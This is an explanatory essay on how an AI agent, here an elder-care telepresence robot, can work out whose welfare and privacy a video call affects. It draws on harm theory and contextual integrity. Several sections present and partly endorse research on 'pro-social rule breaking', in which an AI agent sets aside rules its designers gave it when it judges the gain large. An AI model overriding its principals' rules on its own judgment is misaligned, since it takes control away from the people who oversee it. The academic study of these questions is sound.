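# Identifying the Stakeholders of an AI Agent's Action: The Elder-Care Telepresence Robot

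## What is the telepresence robot example, and what problem does it pose?

Machine ethics is the branch of AI research that tries to build software and robots whose choices take account of right and wrong. Much of it deals with how a machine should weigh benefits against harms. But the machine first needs a list of the people who could benefit or be harmed, and in ordinary surroundings nobody gives it that list.

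The example comes from *Immune moral models?* (Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur, 2022), a paper by three computer scientists at University College Dublin that first appeared as a preprint in 2021. A robot in an elder-care facility tries to place a video call to a patient's family member. If the patient is in their own room, the only stakeholders are the patient and the family member. If the patient is socialising in the lounge, the other patients there become stakeholders too, because the call can affect their privacy preferences. The robot, the participants and the purpose of the call are the same in both places, but in the lounge the robot has perhaps a dozen people to consider instead of two.

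An AI agent is a software system or robot that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. A stakeholder is anyone whose interests or claims a given action can affect, and the stakeholder set is all the stakeholders of one action in one context. A bystander is a person near the action who neither asked for it nor takes part in it, like the other patients in the lounge. A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf and instructions the agent acts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in the constitution it published for them in January 2026 that a model should give weight to its principals' instructions and act on their behalf, while it should give weight to the interests of others, such as third parties in a conversation. By this distinction, the other patients cannot give the robot orders, but it still has to consider their interests.

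The field uses "stakeholder" more loosely than these definitions do. The same Anthropic document also uses "stakeholders in an interaction" to mean the principals. Research on care robots usually applies the word to a whole deployment rather than a single action. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), a study of a companion robot in a home for the elderly, lists residents, caregivers and therapists as direct stakeholders. It counts relatives and bystanders as indirect ones, although a relative is one of the two central people in a video call.

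### What the robot does, and who is on each end

A telepresence robot is a mobile robot with a camera, microphone and screen through which a distant person sees, hears and talks. For *The Impact of Telepresence Robots on Family Caregivers and Residents*, Hung, Wong and colleagues (2025) studied a model in five Canadian care homes that has a tablet on a height-adjustable pole with a wheeled base. A daughter, for example, can call from her phone or laptop, drive the robot up to her father's chair and start talking. He does not have to recognise a ringtone, find a device or press a button, which matters a good deal because many of the residents have dementia. In these homes the distant relative is the caller and the resident is the receiver. The Dublin example can use the same labels, "caller" for the distant person and "receiver" for the resident, although there the call goes out from the resident's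 side.

These calls appear to help both residents and their family caregivers. Over two months with the robots, the average score of 17 family caregivers on a caregiver-burden questionnaire fell from 21.5 to 15.8, and the average loneliness score of 18 residents fell from 11.1 to 9.8. The study had no control group, so some of the change may reflect the researchers' attention or growing familiarity with the technology. Still, if a robot refused every call with a third person in view, residents and caregivers would lose something of value.

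Unlike the Canadian robots, the robot in the Dublin example places the call itself. In the Canadian homes, a family member starts the call and steers the robot. The resident can end a call but cannot start one, and in *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes*, which looked at staff experience with the same kind of robot, family members ended every call. Such a robot is closer to a vehicle than to an agent. The relative, who sees the room through one camera, and any staff nearby have to judge who else is there. The problem that Ramanayake and colleagues describe arises when the robot makes the choices instead.

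Care homes already know that telepresence robots can cause privacy problems in shared spaces such as the lounge. In *Facilitators and barriers to using telepresence robots in aged care settings*, Hung, Wong and colleagues (2022) reviewed 13 publications and found a recurring worry that a family member on a call could witness, and possibly record, private situations or conversations involving other people in the home. Some institutions do not let the robot move about in common areas, while others allow it but warn people that it could be transmitting video.

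The bedroom is also less simple than the example makes it. Some residents in the staff study lived in double-occupancy rooms. *Living with a robot at home* (Hung, Case and colleagues, 2026) describes a family member who called while a staff member was giving care. The staff made sure that the call respected the resident's privacy, and the relative watched the work and thanked them for it, which one staff member found "really meaningful and motivating". That worker had an interest in the call, and in this case she benefited from it. The count of two stakeholders holds for a single room with no visitors, so a robot that had learned to equate "bedroom" with "two stakeholders" would miscount in some of these homes.

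### Why the example stands in a paper about breaking rules

The lounge example takes up one paragraph near the end of a paper about whether machines should sometimes break the rules their designers give them. The idea comes from management research. Morrison introduced the term "pro-social rule breaking" in *Doing the Job Well* (2006) for rule breaking motivated by a desire to promote the welfare of an organisation or one of its stakeholders. Dahling, Chau and colleagues (2010), in *Breaking rules for the right reasons?*, illustrate it with a waiter who gives an upset customer a free dessert against house policy. By their definition, the rule must be explicit and in force, and the employee must break it deliberately, mainly out of an honourable wish to help. This excludes anyone who breaks a rule out of ignorance or ignores one that everybody regards as dead. The behaviour is common. They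 report that about 64 per cent of the participants in one of Morrison's studies could give an example of their own.

Ramanayake and colleagues want something similar in machines because they think fixed rules fail outside small, closed settings. Designers cannot foresee every state of a road or a care home. A self-driving car may have an ethical governor, a component that checks its possible actions and blocks those that break the rules of the road. If crossing a double white line is the only way to avoid a crash, the governor blocks the safest move. In the paper's elder-care case, a robot cannot tell whether a patient is asleep or unconscious. Concern for the patient's safety is a reason to go closer, but doing so could invade the patient's privacy. A designer could add an exception that lets the robot intrude after ten minutes without any body movement, but they object that no one can write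 every exception in advance, just as no one can write every rule. They would rather give the agent a process for judging when to set a rule aside.

Such a process needs a limit, because an agent that broke rules for every small improvement would drive recklessly. Under the proposed condition, the agent should break a rule only when the gain to some people is large and the harm to others is small. An agent can apply that condition only if it knows who the others are.

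Suppose a home bars the robot from making calls in the lounge. A resident there is distressed, and her daughter is the one person who can calm her. A robot that considers only the mother and daughter finds a large benefit and no harm, so it breaks the rule. But a man across the table has told the staff that he does not want to appear on anyone's screen. A robot that considers him might still place the call, or it might first ask the resident to come with it to a quieter corner. A robot that overlooks him never weighs his objection, so it counts the harm to him as zero. Because a rule like this exists to protect exactly the people the robot is likely to overlook, this error makes the robot more likely to break it. Overlooking someone who would benefit from the call has the opposite effect, making the robot more likely to follow the rule needlessly.

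Agents that never break a rule have the same difficulty. Ramanayake and colleagues point out that an agent's actions can affect different sets of stakeholders in different ways whether or not it follows the rules. Their real-world example is a hospital algorithm for allocating Covid-19 vaccines, which they attribute to Harvard, although the news article they cite is about Stanford. Its rules did not consider staff's exposure to Covid-19 patients, and frontline doctors lost out. These rules missed a fact that made certain people's claims urgent, which is related to but slightly different from the careless robot's failure to consider the people in the lounge at all.

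### The vaccination experiment

To find out when people think a rule should be set aside, researchers recruited 156 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and social networks. Each participant imagined volunteering at a local vaccination centre during the Covid-19 pandemic. The government has published a schedule that gives scarce doses to the groups at highest risk first. A local official then offers to let the centre divert some doses to local celebrities aged 20 to 40, who will promote the vaccine and win over sceptics. Everyone whose dose goes to a celebrity waits two more weeks. However, 300 people in the region have compromised immune systems and cannot receive the vaccine, so they depend on wide uptake among everyone else.

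Each participant saw one of three versions, which differed in how much harm the delay would do. In the high-risk version, the people losing their place are frontline health workers in a country with a high infection rate. In the medium-risk version, they are people over 75, who are unlikely to catch the virus while movement restrictions last but likely to die if they do. In the low-risk version, they are between 50 and 75. Participants then stated the largest percentage of scheduled people they would reschedule and the smallest percentage of the community that the celebrities should have to convince. They also completed a six-item scale, adapted from Morrison's, measuring how likely they would be to break the rule.

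| Mean answer | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest acceptable share of people to reschedule | 22.4% | 34.7% | 49.8% |
| Smallest acceptable share of people for the celebrities to convince | 32.8% | 42.6% | 43.6% |
| Rule-breaking score | 2.10 | 2.47 | 3.02 |

Participants were less willing to break the rule when the people losing their doses faced a higher risk. The rule-breaking scores differed significantly between all three versions. For the share of people to reschedule, the low-risk answers differed clearly from the others, but the difference between medium and high risk just missed significance (p = 0.053). Answers to that question varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. The share of people the celebrities should convince did not differ significantly between the versions (p = 0.092), so there is no sign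 that participants demanded a larger benefit when the harm was larger. If anything, the averages suggest they demanded a smaller one.

The authors conclude from this that people who break rules for others' sake are not simply maximising total welfare. They argue that a pure utilitarian would weigh the 300 immunocompromised people against the 100 doses at stake and give every dose to the celebrities in all three versions. This argument is too quick, because a utilitarian counts harms as well as benefits and so would also postpone fewer people when each postponement is more dangerous. The results show that people are sensitive to harm, which several moral theories predict. The authors advise that machines should never allow a gain that comes from significant harm to some stakeholders. This is a reasonable safeguard, but it goes further than these results support.

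The design also limits what the answers mean. Participants had to enter a number between 1 and 100 for both percentages, so even a person who thought the whole scheme wrong could not enter zero and had to reschedule someone. The rule-breaking score is therefore a better guide to willingness. There were only two courses of action, and the authors accept that a third, such as doing nothing, might have changed the results. The three groups of patients also differ in more than their risk, so some participants may have protected the health workers out of gratitude or because a hospital needs its staff.

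The experiment differs from the situation of the robot in the lounge because participants did not have to identify the stakeholders themselves. The scenario specified who would lose by the change (the people waiting two more weeks), who would gain (society at large, and the 300 in particular), and that the volunteer would neither benefit nor suffer. That list left out the celebrities, who surely benefit from jumping the queue and receiving a vaccine, but whose utility is not one of the two in the analysis. The experiment therefore measures how people trade one group's interests against another's after someone else has named the groups.

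The paper's discussion of future work calls identifying stakeholders "critical" to pro-social rule breaking, uses the telepresence robot to show why, and asks for more research on finding the relevant stakeholders of a situation. The paper proposes no method, though it argues elsewhere that an agent may act on partial knowledge if it learns from the outcome. *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023) later applied the broader idea of pro-social rule breaking to a care robot. Much of the difficulty is in deciding who is relevant. A camera and some software can count the people in a lounge, but the count does not establish whether the call affects the woman asleep in the far corner, the man whose conversation with a nurse the microphone is picking up, or the resident in the corridor who is about to walk in.

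## What makes someone a stakeholder in a single action?

The most widely used definition of a stakeholder comes from business strategy. Freeman (1984), in *Strategic Management*, a book for company managers, applies the word to everyone who "can affect or is affected by" an organisation's pursuit of its aims. The definition includes those who "can affect" a firm because managers need to pay attention to anyone who can obstruct its plans, even a terrorist group, whatever they think of its demands. Freeman also has a strategic reason for including people a firm merely affects. Groups that had no influence over firms in the 1960s had acquired it by the 1980s, largely because firms had ignored their effects on these groups.

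A robot in a care home needs a different reason to count someone as a stakeholder. A woman with dementia who is asleep in the lounge will probably never make trouble for anybody, and Freeman accepts that in practice a firm must be willing to ignore groups that have little or no impact on it at the time. The robot could ignore her by that standard, so if she counts, it is because of how the call may affect her.

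Being able to affect a single action therefore does not make someone a stakeholder in it. A porter whose trolley blocks the corridor can affect whether the robot reaches the receiver, and a technician can switch the robot off. The robot may have to predict what they will do, just as it has to monitor its battery charge, but this gives neither of them a stake in the call. The porter has a stake only if the call affects him, for example by making him late with the lunches.

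The "is affected" criterion still applies to a single action, but it has to be much more precise. A firm can often work with broad categories such as customers and suppliers, while the robot has to decide whether one particular man at a table is a stakeholder before it places the call.

### A formal test

An action can bear on a person in two ways. It can change how well their life goes, or it can infringe a claim they hold, such as a legal right or a promise that somebody has made to them. A test for a single action can combine the two:

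$$i \in S(a,c) \iff \big|\,\mathbb{E}[W_i \mid a,c] - B_i(c)\,\big| > \theta \;\text{ or }\; a \text{ infringes a claim that } i \text{ holds in } c$$

- $i$ is a person, $a$ is an action such as calling from the lounge, and $c$ is the context, which includes who is in the room and what the home's rules are.
- $S(a,c)$ is the stakeholder set of that action in that context.
- $W_i$ is the person's welfare. $\mathbb{E}[W_i \mid a,c]$ is its expected value, an average over everything that might happen, with likelier outcomes weighing more. The robot has to estimate it before acting.
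- $B_i(c)$ is the baseline, the level of welfare with which the test compares that estimate.
- $\theta$ is a threshold that keeps out trivial effects. Without it, the faint hum of the robot's motors would make a stakeholder of everyone within earshot.

The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. A resident who loves hearing about other people's grandchildren is a stakeholder in the call, and so is the man who hates being on screen.

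Much of the literature on harm starts from the work of the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who based his account on interests, the things in which a person has a stake. He argues that an earthquake can defeat someone's interests, but that in the usual legal sense a person suffers harm only when human beings, individually or through organisations, invade those interests. In his later work on criminal law, a setback to someone's interests counts as harm only if it also wrongs them. This strict definition suits criminal law, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* presents his principle as one about when the state has a good reason to make conduct a crime.

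The test above requires only one of the two conditions, while Feinberg requires both, because passing it means only that the robot has to take the person into account, not that anyone faces criminal punishment. A patient who dies after refusing life-saving surgery suffers a terrible setback, although the surgeon who respects the refusal does not wrong him. If a caller secretly watches a man undress, the caller wrongs him even though he may never be worse off. For this purpose, it also doesn't matter that a robot is not human, although a court would have to look for the person or company responsible for it.

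Keeping the two conditions apart also helps meet a requirement that Rabenberg, in *Harm*, accepts from the philosopher Ben Bradley, that a theory of harm should not presuppose that harming is wrong. The welfare condition depends only on whether someone's life goes better or worse, and the claim condition deals with wrongs separately.

### Compared with what?

The simplest baseline is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a mathematical definition of harm that allows this baseline. It measures an action's harm by how much better off the person would have been, on average, had the agent taken some default action. Cases in which the person would have been worse off count towards a separate measure of benefit. This baseline works well for an unexpected call. If the man at the table would otherwise have had a quiet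 afternoon, the call should be compared with that.

Using "do nothing" as the baseline works badly when doing nothing is the action in question. Suppose a daughter calls her mother every day at three, and one day the robot declines to connect them. The refusal is no different from the baseline, so nobody counts as a stakeholder in it, not even the mother. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) makes the same objection in a medical setting: if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody does no harm. Richens and colleagues answer criticism of this kind by saying that they never called the default action harmless, only that an action cannot be harmful compared with itself. They add that where somebody has a duty to act, the default should be the action that duty requires. This is a fair reply, but it means that "do nothing" cannot be the baseline everywhere.

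Comparing the action with doing nothing also misleads when something else would have had the same effect. Suppose the robot's call puts the man at the table on screen, and a nurse decides to wait when she was about to make a video call from the same spot. He would have been on screen even without the robot, so by this comparison the robot's call made no difference to him. Philosophers call this preemption. In their example, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him, and it seems absurd to conclude that the heart attack did him no harm.

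To handle such cases, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm by two conditions:

1. The outcome is worse for the person than a default level of welfare.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their test for causation lets us change the action while holding other facts as they actually were. In the lounge, the nurse did not make her call. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the robot's call, the man is not on the screen, so the robot's call is a cause of his being on it. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by leaving out the effect that runs through the nurse. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller choose which effects to leave out, and so tailor the result.

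A more demanding baseline is the best thing the robot could have done for the person. This makes the mother a stakeholder in the refused call, because she would have been better off with it. However, a robot that calls one resident's daughter could have called another resident's son instead, or read aloud to somebody else, so nearly every resident becomes a stakeholder in every call. The literature on harm has a similar puzzle. If Batman keeps golf clubs that he might have given to Robin, Robin is worse off than he could have been, but it seems wrong to say that Batman has harmed him.

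The best alternative also depends on which options the designer lists. In one example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car avoids hitting a stationary vehicle by steering into the safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer compares this with the worse crash that the car avoided. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have steered around the obstacle without injury. Whether the car did the best it could for Bob depends on whether alerting him was one of its options. In a care home, the designer is most likely to leave out the option of asking the other residents first.

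The remaining candidate is what the person could normally expect, or what others owe them. This is roughly how Beckers and colleagues use their default level of welfare. A customer who leaves no tip puts an American waiter below his default, but not a waiter in a European country where nobody expects a tip. Robin may have a complaint about the golf clubs after all if he is Batman's long-serving caddy and has received a new set every season. By the same reasoning, the mother who is used to a call at three is a stakeholder in the robot's refusal.

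In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues widen the default from a single level to a range. If guests at a child's birthday party usually bring a present worth between $15 and $20, a present in that range is neither a harm nor a benefit. Such a range could replace an arbitrary threshold $\theta$. Someone who sits in a lounge can expect some noise and occasional interruptions, and a call that adds no more than that leaves them about as well off as they expected to be.

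A weakness of this baseline is that it shifts as people get used to things. The same paper describes a patient whose medication keeps her stable without curing her. Once she has adapted to it, her present condition becomes a reasonable default, and continuing the medication no longer counts as harm. That seems right for the patient, but the same reasoning is more troubling in a home where cameras run all day. Residents may come to expect the cameras, so that a call takes away nothing they were counting on. The claim condition still gives them some protection, because getting used to a camera is different from agreeing to it.

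Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, and they consider this a strength. People who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may have different defaults in mind, and the definition makes their disagreement explicit. This is useful for analysing a dispute afterwards, but a robot needs an answer before it acts, so somebody has to choose the default in advance.

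Richens and colleagues raise a further objection with a case where using a default level of welfare seems to put blame on the wrong person. Alice has no obligation to give Bob her golf clubs, and she keeps them. Eve then robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. Alice did not know about Eve's plan. To count Eve's robbery as a harm, the default has to be higher than Bob's welfare after the robbery. But then Alice's decision also meets both conditions, so she counts as having harmed him too. This is a strong objection to a theory of harm, but it matters less for a list of stakeholders, because Alice's decision did make a difference to Bob, and saying so does not accuse her of anything.

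A designer can therefore use different baselines for different purposes. To judge a single call, the robot could test each person against both "no call" and "what they could normally expect", and include anyone who passes either test. Including someone wrongly usually means only a little extra reasoning for the robot, while leaving someone out can reverse its decision. Using the best alternative as the baseline would include too many people for judging a single call, but it suits the separate question of how to share the robot's time among residents.

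### Risk without result

Because the test uses expectations, a person can be a stakeholder even if nothing happens to them. Suppose the robot has to squeeze past a frail resident to reach the receiver, there is a 1 per cent chance that it knocks her over, and a fall would reduce her welfare by 50 units. Her expected loss is 0.5 units, so with a threshold of 0.1 she is a stakeholder, even if the robot then gets past her safely.

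However, an average can hide effects that cancel each other out. An unfamiliar voice from the screen might delight a confused resident (+1) or frighten her (−1), with equal probability. Her expected change is zero, so the test as written excludes her, even though the call is certain to affect her.

Richens and colleagues show how to repair this with an example about two treatments for a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Under both, 80 per cent survive. But half of the people whom Treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, so it harms 10 per cent of patients, while Treatment 1 harms none. In general, with $\bar{a}$ for the default action, the change in a person's expected welfare is the expected benefit $b_i$ minus the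 expected harm $h_i$:

$$\mathbb{E}[W_i \mid a,c] - \mathbb{E}[W_i \mid \bar{a},c] = \mathbb{E}[b_i \mid a,c] - \mathbb{E}[h_i \mid a,c]$$

The difference is 40 minus 10 percentage points for Treatment 2 and 30 minus 0 for Treatment 1. A better welfare condition is that either the expected benefit or the expected harm is greater than $\theta$, whatever the difference between them. The confused resident is then in the set, because her expected benefit and expected harm are both 0.5.

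Beckers and colleagues instead calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20 per cent. They compare each treatment with every alternative, so they count patients who die after Treatment 1 but would have survived with Treatment 2. Both methods rank Treatment 1 as less harmful, but only the other method makes it harmless, which again shows how much the result depends on the baseline.

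All these versions require the robot to estimate what would have happened otherwise, which it cannot learn just by recording how people are after each call. A resident who becomes distressed every afternoon at four will be distressed after a four o'clock call, whether or not the call contributed. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what people care about, any objective that depends only on actions and observed outcomes can lead to needlessly harmful choices after some change in the environment, even if the agent retrains. Their example is an investment assistant that tries to avoid risk. Because its objective treats losses from the market like losses the assistant causes, it never chooses a trade that would add a guaranteed $10 to its client's return, and may cancel her investment instead.

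### People who never notice the camera

Suppose a resident with dementia faces the screen throughout a call. She never notices the camera, and nobody tells her about it. Whether her welfare has changed depends on what welfare is. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* contrasts two utilitarian answers. For a classical utilitarian, only experience matters, so an unfulfilled desire does not harm a person who never learns of it. A preference utilitarian such as the philosopher R. M. Hare holds that the unfulfilled desire can be a harm in itself.

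Dementia makes the second answer harder to apply. A woman who refused all her life to be photographed may no longer have a view about it, and the theory then needs a rule for whether her earlier wish still counts. She could also be a stakeholder under the first answer. The caller might record the scene and share it, and someone who recognises her might later mention it and upset her. This is unlikely, but the expected loss could still exceed the threshold.

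The claim condition gives a more direct answer, because people keep their claims even when they stop paying attention. If the home has promised this woman that it will not show her on video, the call breaks that promise whether or not she looks up.

The same condition covers people who are fully aware of their interests and lose nothing. A caller might glimpse a man through an open door while a nurse helps him dress. The man never finds out, and he would not have cared much if he had. Judged by either his experience or his preferences, his welfare seems unchanged. He could still reasonably say that someone should have closed the door or asked him. If he had agreed to the camera beforehand, he would have given up this claim, but the welfare condition would still apply because the call might upset him.

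The robot now needs a list of claims instead of a list of people, and this may be just as hard to draw up. A broad definition of a claim would give one to everyone in the building, while a strict definition might again exclude the woman facing the camera. The care home's existing records help, because many of these claims already appear in consent forms, house rules and objections that residents have made to staff. The robot can look them up without first deciding who its stakeholders are, so the test is not circular. Other claims are unwritten, and those about being seen and heard in a shared room depend on the room's privacy norms.

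### What one omission costs

An example with invented numbers shows how leaving out stakeholders can change a decision. The robot can place a call from the lounge, where five other residents are sitting, or first take the receiver to her bedroom. The bedroom call is worth a little less to the caller, who has to wait, and noticeably less to the receiver, who was enjoying the lounge. Both options are measured against making no call.

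| Change in welfare | Call from the lounge | Move to the bedroom, then call |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | +1 | +0.8 |
| Receiver | +1 | +0.6 |
| Each of the five other residents | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total for caller and receiver | 2 | 1.4 |
| Total for all seven people | −0.5 | 1.4 |

A robot that counts only the caller and receiver picks the lounge, which scores 2 against the bedroom's 1.4. Counting all seven people lowers the lounge's score to −0.5 and leaves the bedroom's at 1.4, so the robot picks the bedroom instead. The values and the addition are correct in both cases. But a robot that counts only two people would still rate its choice as a good one, because its total omits all the losses it caused.

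Even a complete list of stakeholders does not protect everyone if the robot only adds up their gains and losses. With one other resident in the lounge, the total there is 1.5, still higher than the bedroom's 1.4, so the robot lets that resident lose 0.5 for a combined gain of 0.1. With two other residents, the lounge total falls to 1 and the robot chooses the bedroom, so the first resident is protected only because someone else is sitting nearby.

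A rule that no one may lose more than 0.4 removes this dependence. His loss of 0.5 is over the limit, so the rule forbids the lounge call even when he is the only other resident there. Ramanayake and colleagues advised that machines should never accept a gain that comes from significant harm to some stakeholders, and a cap is one way to put a number on "significant". But the cap would forbid the call even if the receiver were so distressed that it was worth 20 to her. It would also allow a call in which thirty people each lost 0.4, so the robot still has to add up the losses.

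Richens and colleagues offer a softer rule, which subtracts an extra penalty equal to the amount of harm multiplied by $\lambda$, a number that expresses how averse to harm the agent should be. If the robot applies this to the total with one other resident, the lounge scores $1.5 - 0.5\lambda$, and the bedroom scores higher once $\lambda$ is greater than 0.2. Beckers and colleagues propose another softer rule, which adds a fixed penalty when the average harm to some identifiable group, which may be a single person, exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set margin. With a margin of 0.3, the penalty applies to the lone resident, who loses 0.5 when the average harm among the three people is about 0.17. It does not apply to the five residents, who each lose 0.5 when the average among seven people is about 0.36, but in that case the bedroom already has the higher ordinary total.

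Changing the baseline does not change how the totals rank, provided that the robot counts the same people for both options, because both totals shift by the same amount. But it can change what a cap forbids. If the receiver could normally expect to take her calls in the lounge, she loses 0.4 by being moved, which is exactly the limit. Changing the threshold is more dangerous. If a designer sets $\theta$ at 0.6 to save the robot work, all five residents fail the welfare condition. Unless they hold a claim, the lounge again has the higher total, 2 to 1.4. The cap does not protect them either, because the robot checks it only for stakeholders.

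## Why does a bystander become a stakeholder?

Residents in a lounge can already see and hear one another, and they know who falls asleep after lunch and who quarrels with the nurses. If a neighbour across the room may watch a man eat, it is not obvious what the man loses when the neighbour's daughter sees the same thing on a video call. If he loses nothing, the robot has no reason to count him as a stakeholder.

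The philosopher Jesper Ryberg used an argument of this kind about street cameras. He imagined an elderly woman called Mrs Aremac ("camera" spelled backwards), who can no longer go out and watches the street from her window. She violates nobody's privacy. Ryberg argues that a modern camera doesn't either, because it can zoom in and follow people much as she does. Lever (2007), in *Mrs. Aremac and the Camera*, replies that Mrs Aremac daydreams, while a camera watches continuously. She also watches to pass the time, while the police watch to act on what they see. And a government has to justify watching people in a way that a private person does not, because it has more power over them.

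Most of this reply is about the police and does not apply to a lounge. A daughter who lives too far away to visit is more like Mrs Aremac, since the screen may be her only way to take part in her mother's life. But Lever also argues that whether looking invades someone's privacy can depend on permission as well as on what the onlooker sees. In one American case, a woman sued for invasion of privacy because her doctor had brought an assistant to her home birth without asking her. The assistant saw nothing that the doctor couldn't see, but did not have her permission to be there. Similarly, a man who accepts that his neighbours can see him has not agreed to be seen by everyone they might bring in on a screen.

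### Contextual integrity

The theory of contextual integrity gives a more systematic answer. Its author, Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech, holds that people have privacy when information about them flows as the norms of its setting allow. On this view privacy is not secrecy, as Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, explains. A patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor gives up no privacy, because patients and doctors expect information to flow that way. If the doctor passed the same symptoms to her employer, that would break the norm. To check a flow against the norms, one has to specify five things:

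1. The **subject** is the person the information is about.
2. The **sender** passes it on.
3. The **recipient** gets it.
4. The **type of information** is its subject matter, such as a diagnosis or a salary.
5. The **terms of transmission**, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle, are the conditions on which it flows. For example, the subject consents, the recipient promises confidence, or each side can see the other.

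The table shows these for a man eating lunch in the lounge. The middle column adds an in-person visit, because the neighbour's daughter could also see him by walking in.

| | A neighbour sees him | The neighbour's daughter sees him on a visit | The daughter sees him on a video call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The man, as a resident | The man, as a resident | The man, as a resident |
| Sender | The man himself, by sitting there | The man himself, by sitting there | The home, through its robot |
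| Recipient | A fellow resident | A visitor | A distant relative, and anyone near her screen |
| Type of information | How he looks, eats and talks | How he looks, eats and talks | The same, as far as the camera and microphone pick it up |
| Terms of transmission | Each sees the other, and nobody keeps a copy | He sees her arrive and can stop talking or leave | He may not know that she is watching, or whether she is recording |

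The objection is right that the subject and the type of information stay the same. The recipient is now someone from outside the home, but so is a visitor, so that cannot be the whole difference. The terms of transmission matter more. Nissenbaum makes this point against people who defend a video camera by saying that any passer-by could see its subjects. The subjects cannot see who is watching through the camera, as they could with a passer-by.

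A telepresence robot restores some of this reciprocity because its screen faces the same way as its camera. A man in view can usually see the caller's face if he notices the robot and his eyesight is good enough. But the microphone also picks up people behind the robot, who cannot see the screen. Nobody in the lounge can see who is sitting next to the caller, off camera.

A context consists of roles, activities and purposes, and Nissenbaum also warns against equating it with a place. One room can therefore hold several contexts. Two friends playing cards in the lounge are in a home setting, while a nurse asking the man beside them about his medication is providing health care. The same microphone can pick up both conversations, but stricter norms apply to the nurse's.

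Under the theory, a flow that breaks an established norm is only provisionally a violation. The final judgment depends on whose interests the new practice serves or damages, how it affects values such as fairness and autonomy, and whether it supports the purposes of the context. Nissenbaum illustrates the last test with medical confidentiality. Patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and that of others. Similarly, residents might stay in their rooms to avoid the camera, and the lounge would then no longer provide company for anyone, including the woman receiving the call. But contact with families is also one of the purposes of a care home, so the call could still be acceptable under the theory.

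The robot can list the stakeholders without that final verdict. A provisional violation is enough to suggest that the call may infringe a claim the man holds, which would make him a stakeholder.

### Disputes about the theory

One criticism is that people will not agree on which norms apply. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, draws this criticism from the sociologist James Rule and adds that a norm may lose its authority outside the context that shaped it. Nissenbaum compared web searches with library searches and concluded that search companies should keep users' searches confidential, as librarians do. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, points out that libraries also ask for identification before they lend a book, so by the same comparison Google could demand a driving licence before it answers a query.

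The lounge has the same problem, because a designer who wants to permit the call can choose to compare the lounge to a café, where people expect to end up in the background of other people's calls. If it is like a living room, the caller should ask before showing anyone else. If it is like a hospital ward, almost no information should leave the room.

Some homes have a closer comparison in their own photography rules. *A Telepresence Robot in Residential Care*, by Niemelä, van Aerschot and colleagues, describes a Finnish home that let people photograph only their own relatives. When a robot arrived, the care workers wanted the same rule to apply to it, even if it recorded nothing. This norm comes from the same home and covers much the same activity, so Prégent's objection to borrowed norms has little force here.

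Another criticism, made by the legal scholar Lisa Austin and summarized by Prégent, is that once a society is used to public surveillance, a theory built on that society's norms can no longer explain what is wrong with the surveillance. A baseline of what people normally expect has the same weakness. Diamantis thinks companies could exploit it in court by changing their practices so gradually that no single step departs much from what people already accept. A care home could make the same kind of gradual change without meaning to, by allowing the robot in bedrooms, then in the corridor, and then in the lounge at quiet times.

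Norms can also be unjust from the start. In *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change*, O'Neill (2022) proposed a broader version of the theory that favours existing norms by default but includes a way to re-evaluate them. Van de Poel (2022) responded in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, warning that such an approach might miss some morally relevant effects of a technology. If staff have always discussed residents with dementia as if they were not in the room, a robot that announced those residents' medication aloud would break no established norm.

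Nissenbaum accepts that the theory is conservative, but only as a starting point. She presumes that established norms reflect a settled compromise between many interests, and relies on the second stage to expose norms that merely suit the powerful. Prégent answers that a practice reaches the second stage only if the first has flagged it. This reply is strong when change is gradual. A home could reduce the problem by comparing each new use of the robot with how things were before the first robot arrived, rather than with how they were last month.

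Prégent mainly argues that some technologies, such as the contraceptive pill and the World Wide Web, change a context so deeply that for a while it has no settled norms, and Nissenbaum's theory can judge them only in retrospect. When a case has no clear predecessor, Nissenbaum allows an evaluator to describe the information flow and go straight to interests, values and purposes. A video call in a care home is probably too familiar to unsettle norms this deeply.

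These disputes matter more for deciding whether a call is acceptable than for deciding whom to consider. If reasonable people disagree about whether a man in the lounge has a claim not to appear on screen, their disagreement is a reason to count him as a stakeholder.

### Interests other than privacy

Contextual integrity deals only with information, and a robot that transmits nothing can still affect the people around it.

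Bystanders have an interest in peace and quiet. Everyone nearby can hear a call that is loud enough for a receiver with poor hearing. When researchers in Finland drove a robot through shared areas, some residents did not realise that the human voice was coming from it, and at least one angrily told it to go away. Some disturbances are welcome, though. One resident in the Finnish home enjoyed watching her grandchild play the piano, and her neighbours might have liked it too.

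Physical safety matters because the robot moves among people who may be frail, slow or unable to see it. The daughters who called into that home found the robot hard to drive because its camera showed little of the space around it. A robot that steers itself needs to detect a walking stick or an outstretched foot, and switching off its camera to protect privacy could make this harder.

Dignity overlaps with privacy but isn't the same. A stranger may see a woman through the robot while she is shouting in confusion, when she would least want to be seen. But a robot can also fail to respect people without revealing anything about them, for example by parking between two friends who are talking.

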